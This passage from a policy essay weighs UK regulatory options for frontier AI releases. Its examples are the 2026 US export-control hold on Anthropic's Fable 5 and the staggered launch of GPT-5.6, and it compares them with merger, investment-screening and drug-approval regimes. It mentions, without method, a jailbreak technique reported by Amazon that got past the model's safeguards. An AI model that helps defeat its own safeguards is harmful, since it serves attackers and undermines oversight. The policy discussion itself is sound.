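The two sides also disagree about what they said to each other. Officials describe hours of pleading, while a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. President Trump differed from his own officials, saying in an interview posted on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

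### An export law put to a new use

Anthropic could not have learned from the published rules that it needed permission. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

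Officials often send such private notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that those letters concern particular buyers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown found two more departures from the department's past practice. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department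 had exceeded its authority.

### The terms of Fable's return

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked when access would be restored, by what criteria, and who would decide.

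They had asked for a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again but leaving Fable 5 restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he considered the safeguards against diversion appropriate, but that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

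Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order, though strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

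Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a set of security commitments as a condition of lifting the controls, whereas Anthropic presents its four as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals.

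Some of these promises, whoever suggested them, went well beyond the flaw that Amazon had reported. A company cannot easily refuse extra requests while its flagship model is offline.

### GPT-5.6 and a licence without published rules

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release, according to The Information. Two days later OpenAI offered the model to around 20 companies, each approved by the government. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

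OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the limited release a short-term step taken at the government's request and said such a process should not become the long-term default. The request may have been firmer than this description suggests. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had approved the model, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

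Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, argued in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, late June) that the executive order's voluntary testing had become compulsory approval, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass. He considered the government's safety concerns legitimate. He also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in looser controls.

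Ball expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard. He was too pessimistic, since both models were publicly available by 9 July even though no standard had been published. But officials had allowed the releases without telling the next developer what to do, so his main complaint was still valid.

Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his department had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer can hardly treat a test as voluntary if refusing it might prevent the launch. If Parliament gave British ministers a broad hold power, developers could feel the same pressure to accept AISI's invitations to test their models.

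Ball's own proposal starts with the safety frameworks that developers already publish. Private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, would check whether each company followed its own framework, and common standards could develop later. Developers would know early what they must do, but at first each company would set the standard it was audited against.

### Why this was not a test of a bounded hold

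The Fable 5 case is strong evidence against giving officials an open-ended power, but much weaker evidence against a hold that Parliament might create with defined grounds and a time limit. Lutnick used export law to recall a model that was already on sale, because the US had no statute for AI releases.

Export law was also poorly suited to the problem, because it let him control who could use Fable 5 rather than what the model would do for them. A regulator with powers written for AI could have ordered Anthropic to block some cybersecurity requests while it repaired the safeguards, leaving the rest of the service running.

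Pre-clearance might not have avoided the dispute. Officials had known about the launch and the government had taken part in testing beforehand, so a regulator could easily have cleared Fable 5 on 8 June and received Amazon's report on 11 June. The regulator would still have needed a power to act after release. Anthropic would have had a formal clearance to rely on, and the law could have required new evidence before officials could reverse it, but Amazon's report would probably have counted as new evidence.

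The case also gives some reason to doubt that officials with a hold power will hesitate to use it, since the Commerce Department acted within about a day of Amazon's report. The order affected British customers too. According to Nolan, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline, and no British statute could have kept it running.

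### Six limits Parliament could write into the law

A British Act could define the grounds for a hold, the evidence officials need, the notice and reasons they must give, how long the hold can last, and how a developer can appeal. Anthropic's proposals for limiting an agency's discretion cover some of the same points.

As with open-weight models, the grounds should concern the risk a model adds. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could find the technique. Under such a test, the argument in June would have been about whether a small, cheap model could do the same thing. Officials would have had to answer Anthropic's claim or show that Fable 5 made a larger difference.

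Mayer Brown suggested that the US could publish the technical features that concern it, so that all developers would know whether their models had them. Instead, the Commerce Department formally abolished one of its published rules in November, a control on the parameters of advanced models that it had already said it would not enforce (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Under the combined design, which requires reasonable suspicion at first and stronger proof later, Amazon's report, which the National Security Agency had checked, might well have justified a freeze on 12 June. Officials would have found it harder to continue the freeze if CAISI did rate the original safeguards as highly as Anthropic says. They might have needed to rely on intelligence about China that they could not show the company. British courts can already hear secret evidence in some national security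 cases, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the excluded party's interests.

A duty to give 24 hours' written notice, with the evidence attached, would have given Anthropic time to respond to Amazon's findings or withdraw Fable 5 itself. It would also have left a record of what each side asked for and offered. But attackers can use a hosted model during those 24 hours, so the law would need an exception for imminent harm. Officials who believed they had proof of a dangerous flaw would probably have used that exception in June, so the duty might have changed little.

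Written reasons would have helped more, because Anthropic needed to know what repair would be good enough. It needed little help finding the flaw, since by the evening of the order it had seen what it believed was the relevant report. If Lutnick had stated the requirement on 12 June, both sides could have tested the new filter against it, and demands unrelated to the flaw would have been easier to spot. OpenAI could also have learned what to check in GPT-5.6 from a published summary that left out the technique.

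A time limit would have replaced "until further notice" with a date. Under a 14-day limit, the urgent hold would have expired on 26 June, when Lutnick let Mythos 5 return but kept Fable 5 restricted. He would have had to renew the hold on Fable 5 and explain why, or let it lapse four days earlier than he did. A 90-day limit would not have shortened this hold, but customers would have known the latest date it could end without a renewal. The law should also require new evidence before officials reimpose a hold they have lifted, or they could keep a developer under permanent threat of another one.

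A tribunal required to hear an appeal within seven days would have done so by 19 June. With technical advisers, it could have checked whether other models reproduced Amazon's results and whether a narrower order would have been enough. Anthropic might still have preferred to negotiate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to avoid a long dispute with the government. Requiring reasons and time limits would protect a company even if it never sued.

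None of these limits would have applied to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI delayed it in response to a request. Parliament could require ministers and the regulator to put any such request in writing, publish it once the model launches, and impose no penalty on a developer that declines. Under those rules, OpenAI might still have agreed to the delay, but its rivals would have learned after the launch what officials had asked for and why.

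## Delay, cost and the regulator's workload

Even a regulator that respects every legal limit will delay some safe models, and it will bear very little of the resulting loss.

The developer bears the cost of filing. Under pre-clearance, it has to gather test results, answer questions and pay lawyers for every covered release. Notification under a discretionary hold system can be much shorter, but if officials call in a model, its developer will end up supplying much the same material.

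While a release is delayed, the developer loses sales and its customers go without any improvements in the new model. A wrongful hold prolongs these losses without making the public safer, because the model was harmless.

Taxpayers fund the regulator unless Parliament charges developers a fee, as the US does for merger filings.

In the invented case of 40 releases a year, each delay costs £5 million. Pre-clearance would delay all 38 safe models, costing £190 million a year, while discretionary holds would delay 7.6 of them, costing £38 million. The £152 million difference is more than twice AISI's annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million. If these guesses are roughly right, the cost of delay matters far more than the cost of the regulator's staff.

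### Caseloads in four existing regimes

Merger and investment officials publish figures that show how much work a filing duty creates. The table draws on the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* and the Competition and Markets Authority's *Annual merger investigation outcomes*. It also uses two law firm publications, White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) for national security reviews and Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* for the number of in-depth EU reviews.

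| Regime | Cases | Examined in depth | Changed or cleared with conditions | Blocked, abandoned or taken to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU mergers, 2025 | 384 notified | 2 concluded | 9 | 0 |
| US mergers, year to September 2025 | 2,006 reported | 41 | 9 | 4 abandoned, 5 taken to court |
| UK mergers, 2025 | 881 considered | 4 | 1 after in-depth review | 1 blocked |
| UK national security, year to March 2026 | 1,324 notified | 60 | 8 | 1 blocked |

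The rows are not strictly comparable. The CMA's 881 cases include deals that its own staff found. Its figures also leave out deals that companies changed to avoid an in-depth review. Macfarlanes, a law firm, counts four of these in the financial year 2025/26. Two of the 18 American enforcement actions concerned deals that nobody had reported under the merger law.

Officials examine in depth about 0.5% of mergers in the EU and the UK, 2% of mergers in the US and 4.5% of cases in British security reviews. In the hypothetical AI case, officials with a hold power call in 22% of releases. A regulator that covers only the most capable models will see fewer routine cases than a merger authority does, so it can't expect to decide nearly every case after a brief review.

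The EU figures also show that officials can run an automatic ban without studying every case closely. The European Commission made 88% of its 325 merger decisions in 2025 under a simplified procedure and cleared 97% without conditions. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), it settled the nine conditional cases in the first phase.

Companies in difficult cases wait much longer than the legal time limits. Dechert found that in-depth EU reviews concluded in 2025 took an average of 15.5 months, and first-phase cases ending in conditions took 11.9 months, although the law allows only 25 or 35 working days for that phase. Much of the wait comes before the official clock starts, while companies discuss a draft filing with officials. Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) reports a similar concern that the British security review regime may be too broad and that reviews start late as a result. The government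 also rejected 37 notifications during the year, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). An AI regulator should therefore publish the time from a developer's first approach to the final decision, because officials could take two months to accept a notice and still meet a 21-day limit.

British security officials seem to concentrate on particular cases. Chinese investors made 2% of notifications but accounted for 30% of call-ins, according to White & Case. Many of the remaining filings were probably unnecessary, and ministers plan to exempt internal reorganisations and the appointment of liquidators. Officials also found 43 deals that buyers had completed without the required approval. They accepted assurances instead of imposing fines, and nobody has yet paid a penalty for failing to notify. That leniency is sensible for paperwork errors over a deal that ministers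 can validate later, but it would be a poor precedent for a developer that had already published a model's parameters.

### What a low block rate means

British ministers blocked one deal out of more than 1,300 notifications. This could mean that the paperwork was unnecessary for the other buyers, or that buyers with dangerous plans never applied because they expected a refusal.

The supporter can draw some evidence from the EU's long record on mergers. The European Commission has prohibited only 33 of almost 10,000 mergers since 1990, according to McGrath and Freedman, but companies have withdrawn about 260 notifications, often because of its objections. By the end of May 2025, 201 of the withdrawals had come in the first phase of review and 56 in the second, in-depth phase, according to Commission statistics. Some companies will have withdrawn because their financing failed or they needed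 to correct a form, so the 56 second-phase withdrawals are better evidence of deterrence than the full total.

American officials also change deals without winning in court, so a count of blocked deals misses some of their effect. The Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The agency lost, but it says the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of the overlapping business.

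A low rate can also mean that officials are letting harmful cases through. The CMA took ten of its 2023 cases to an in-depth review, and four of those ended with the deal blocked or abandoned. It took four of its 2025 cases to that stage, and one ended that way. It seems unlikely that mergers became so much safer in two years. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economics consultancy that works on merger cases, argues that the CMA now investigates too few mergers and that a fall in merger activity does not explain the change.

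The best way to separate these explanations is to see what companies do when the rule changes. Wollmann found that competitors merged more often once the US exempted smaller deals from the duty to report. This suggests that the duty had been deterring some mergers, even though officials had blocked very few.

An AI regulator might go years without refusing a model, and ministers looking for savings could then call it useless. To answer them, the regulator would need a better measure of its work than the share of models it blocks. It could record what each developer changed between first filing and launch, and which changes followed a finding by the regulator's testers. If Heron's developer repaired a safeguard because testers had defeated it, the review was worthwhile even though the model was cleared.

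### What medicines regulation shows about delay

Drug regulators can make the mistake of approving a drug that harms people or doesn't work, or of delaying one that would have saved lives. People harmed by an approved drug can appear on the news, but those harmed by a delay usually don't know that a treatment was waiting for approval.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure both in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 American law requiring proof of a drug's effectiveness. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law, and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new products to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to the law. He found little sign that patients had been wasting much money on useless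 new drugs before 1962. Overall, he estimated that the loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

That estimate probably overstates the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the US with Britain, which had not passed the same rules. Research productivity also fell in Britain, though by less. Drug companies may have been running out of easy discoveries in both countries.

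In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting target dates. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the quicker approvals gave patients 140,000 to 310,000 more years of life. Even on an extreme assumption about the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, it estimated that patients lost about 56,000 years. So the FDA cut delay with a moderate loss of safety, largely by employing more people.

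The target dates may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later, or to need a serious safety warning, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the effect is plausible, because a reviewer with an unanswered question and a week left will be tempted to approve the drug. An AI regulator subject to deemed clearance would face even more pressure, since the model would launch whether or not testing had finished.

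*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how strict a drug regulator should be. The usual statistical standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper's method instead picks the standard with the lowest expected harm, counting both the harm from giving patients a useless drug and the harm from denying them a good one. It uses data on how much suffering and death each disease causes.

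For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best standard allowed a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients, the best standard allowed only a 1.2% to 1.5% chance, which is stricter than the usual rule. A single standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

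The general idea also applies to AI, since a regulator should demand more proof where a mistake would do more damage. It could require less proof for a hacking model available only to vetted hospital cybersecurity teams than for the same model published for anyone to download.

The numbers for drugs don't carry over to AI models. A clinical trial has a known error rate because it assigns patients at random, whereas nobody knows how often a safety test misses a dangerous ability in a new model. Most of the risk of a drug falls on the patient who hopes to benefit from it, while an attack using an AI model hurts people who never used it. And a patient with pancreatic cancer may have no alternative to an unapproved drug, but someone waiting for Heron 2 can usually keep working with Heron. For most users, then, a six-week wait for a new model does far less harm than a six-week wait for a new cancer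 drug. Wrongly approving a model may also do far more harm than wrongly approving a drug.

### How many testers the regulator would need

Suppose one team needs six weeks to review a model and works 46 weeks a year. Reviewing all 40 releases under pre-clearance would take 240 team-weeks (40 × 6), or about 5.2 teams. Under a hold, officials call in 8.8 releases on average, which takes about 53 team-weeks. They must also screen all 40 notices, which at one week each brings the total to 93 team-weeks, or about two teams. The hold would need as many people as pre-clearance only if screening took nearly five weeks per release.

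Five teams would supply only 230 team-weeks, so under pre-clearance they would fall further behind each year. Releases also arrive in clusters. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If eight developers applied on the same day and all five teams were free, three applicants would wait six weeks for a review to begin and another six for it to end. With seven teams, only one applicant would queue, but the teams would be idle for about a quarter of the year, which they could use to develop better tests.

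The regulator could avoid most of the extra work by copying the EU's simplified procedure. If officials gave every application one week and kept the six-week review for the same nine or so models, pre-clearance would need about 93 team-weeks, the same as a hold. But they would then miss much the same dangerous models as under a hold, because nobody would test the other 31 thoroughly. To catch more of them, Parliament would have to fund the longer review for those 31 models too.

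Hiring more teams could easily save more than it costs, so money is not the main obstacle. If a team cost £2 million a year, seven would cost £14 million before computing bills. If extra teams cut each wait from six weeks to four, and the cost of waiting fell in proportion, the saving under pre-clearance would be about £63 million a year. The real saving would be smaller, because some experiments take a fixed time however many people run them.

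Finding people to do the testing is harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing in July that the experts needed could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill under discussion would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor thought the agency would eventually need about $100 million. Kratsios suggested bringing experts into government for limited periods. This would help a British regulator too, although testers who expect to return to a developer may hesitate to put a hold on its flagship model.

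### Six weeks in a fast market

Epoch AI has found that the top AI model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A six-week wait would use up most of that time.

How much a delay hurts a developer depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. If pre-clearance makes every model reach Britain six weeks late, each developer still leads the market there for its usual period. The developer loses some revenue, but its British customers lose more, because a better model is nearly always already available abroad. Under a discretionary hold, the regulator might stop one developer while a rival launches freely. The held developer could then lose almost all of its lead, and its customers could switch to the rival.

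A hold costs less overall than pre-clearance, but it concentrates the loss on a few companies, which will fight hard against it. Pre-clearance spreads the loss among customers who, like the patients in Peltzman's study, may never notice it.

Developers could reduce the delay by applying before they finish preparing a launch. If Heron's developer gave testers a nearly final version six weeks before the planned launch, approval might arrive on time. The developer would have to avoid important changes after that, or the testers would have examined a different model from the one on sale. A six-week delay will hardly affect a hospital that takes a year to buy software, but it will matter to a bank repairing a flaw that attackers already know about.

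### AISI's capacity and its access to models

AISI is the obvious source of testers. Mint reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, on top of its annual budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without saying over how many years. AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, though many of them do research unrelated to any particular launch.

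AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report from DSIT, the government's science and technology department. AISI opened in November 2023 and the report runs to March 2026, so it has tested roughly a dozen models a year. Nine call-ins a year would fit within that pace, but 40 full reviews would more than triple it. The total doesn't show how thorough each test was, and a review that must withstand a legal challenge would probably take more work than one that ends in advice.

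Ministers are also reorganising the departments responsible for science and technology. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a change takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models, and asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum, Computer Weekly reported. Turning AISI into a regulator, or building a new one beside it, would cause a second disruption, which is a good reason to start with a small number of reviews and expand.

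A larger staff would be no use without models to test. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that later that month the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

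AISI still had access to some models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it tested. On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain would again be able to test the leading models before launch. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI had resumed work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

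A British law could require Anthropic to supply a model as a condition of selling it in the UK, but the White House could still refuse to agree. Under pre-clearance, a dispute like September's would keep every affected model off the British market until the two governments settled it, even if the developer wanted to cooperate. Under a system of discretionary holds, the models could launch without British examination unless Parliament made lack of access a ground for delay.

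Pre-clearance might give Britain more bargaining power, because American companies would lose sales and could complain to their own government. It would also give the US government a simple way to deny British customers a model. Parliament could let the regulator rely temporarily on American test results when it can't get access to a model, but they would be a weak substitute because CAISI has a small budget and has decided to stop publishing reports.

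### Late launches in Britain

Opponents of either power warn that developers will launch late in Britain or not at all. The UK produces a little over 3% of the world's economic output, so a developer could skip it and keep most of its market. Companies have delayed AI products in Europe over regulation, though none of the best-known cases involved a safety approval.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to British and American users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. It had planned to launch there earlier, but Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not supplied enough information about privacy. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the same regulator asked it to delay training on users' public posts. British users got the assistant that October, and EU users got it in March 2025. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off EU iPhones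 for about five months after their American launch in October 2024. It blamed EU competition rules that might require it to open its system to rivals.

Leaving the EU has not always spared Britain from delays to AI releases. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the UK or the EU until the end of February 2025.

All of these delays began before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They are evidence that companies hold products back when they are unsure how existing rules apply, or when a regulator objects late. They are weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a law with a published threshold and a firm deadline. Each delay lasted longer than a six-week review would have. The companies' explanations call for some caution, because Apple was fighting the competition rules it blamed, and firms often need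 extra time to add languages anyway.

If an application cost £500,000 to prepare, a company expecting £50 million from British customers would pay it, but one expecting £300,000 would not. Britain would therefore lose small foreign suppliers before it lost OpenAI or Google. The regulator could keep more small suppliers by accepting documents that developers already write for California or the EU, and asking only for what is missing.

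Developers of open-weight models have even less reason to apply, since many earn nothing directly from British users. They could exclude Britain in the licence. Meta did this to the EU in September 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people or companies based there. European businesses that respected the licence could not use the models, but criminals could still download them.
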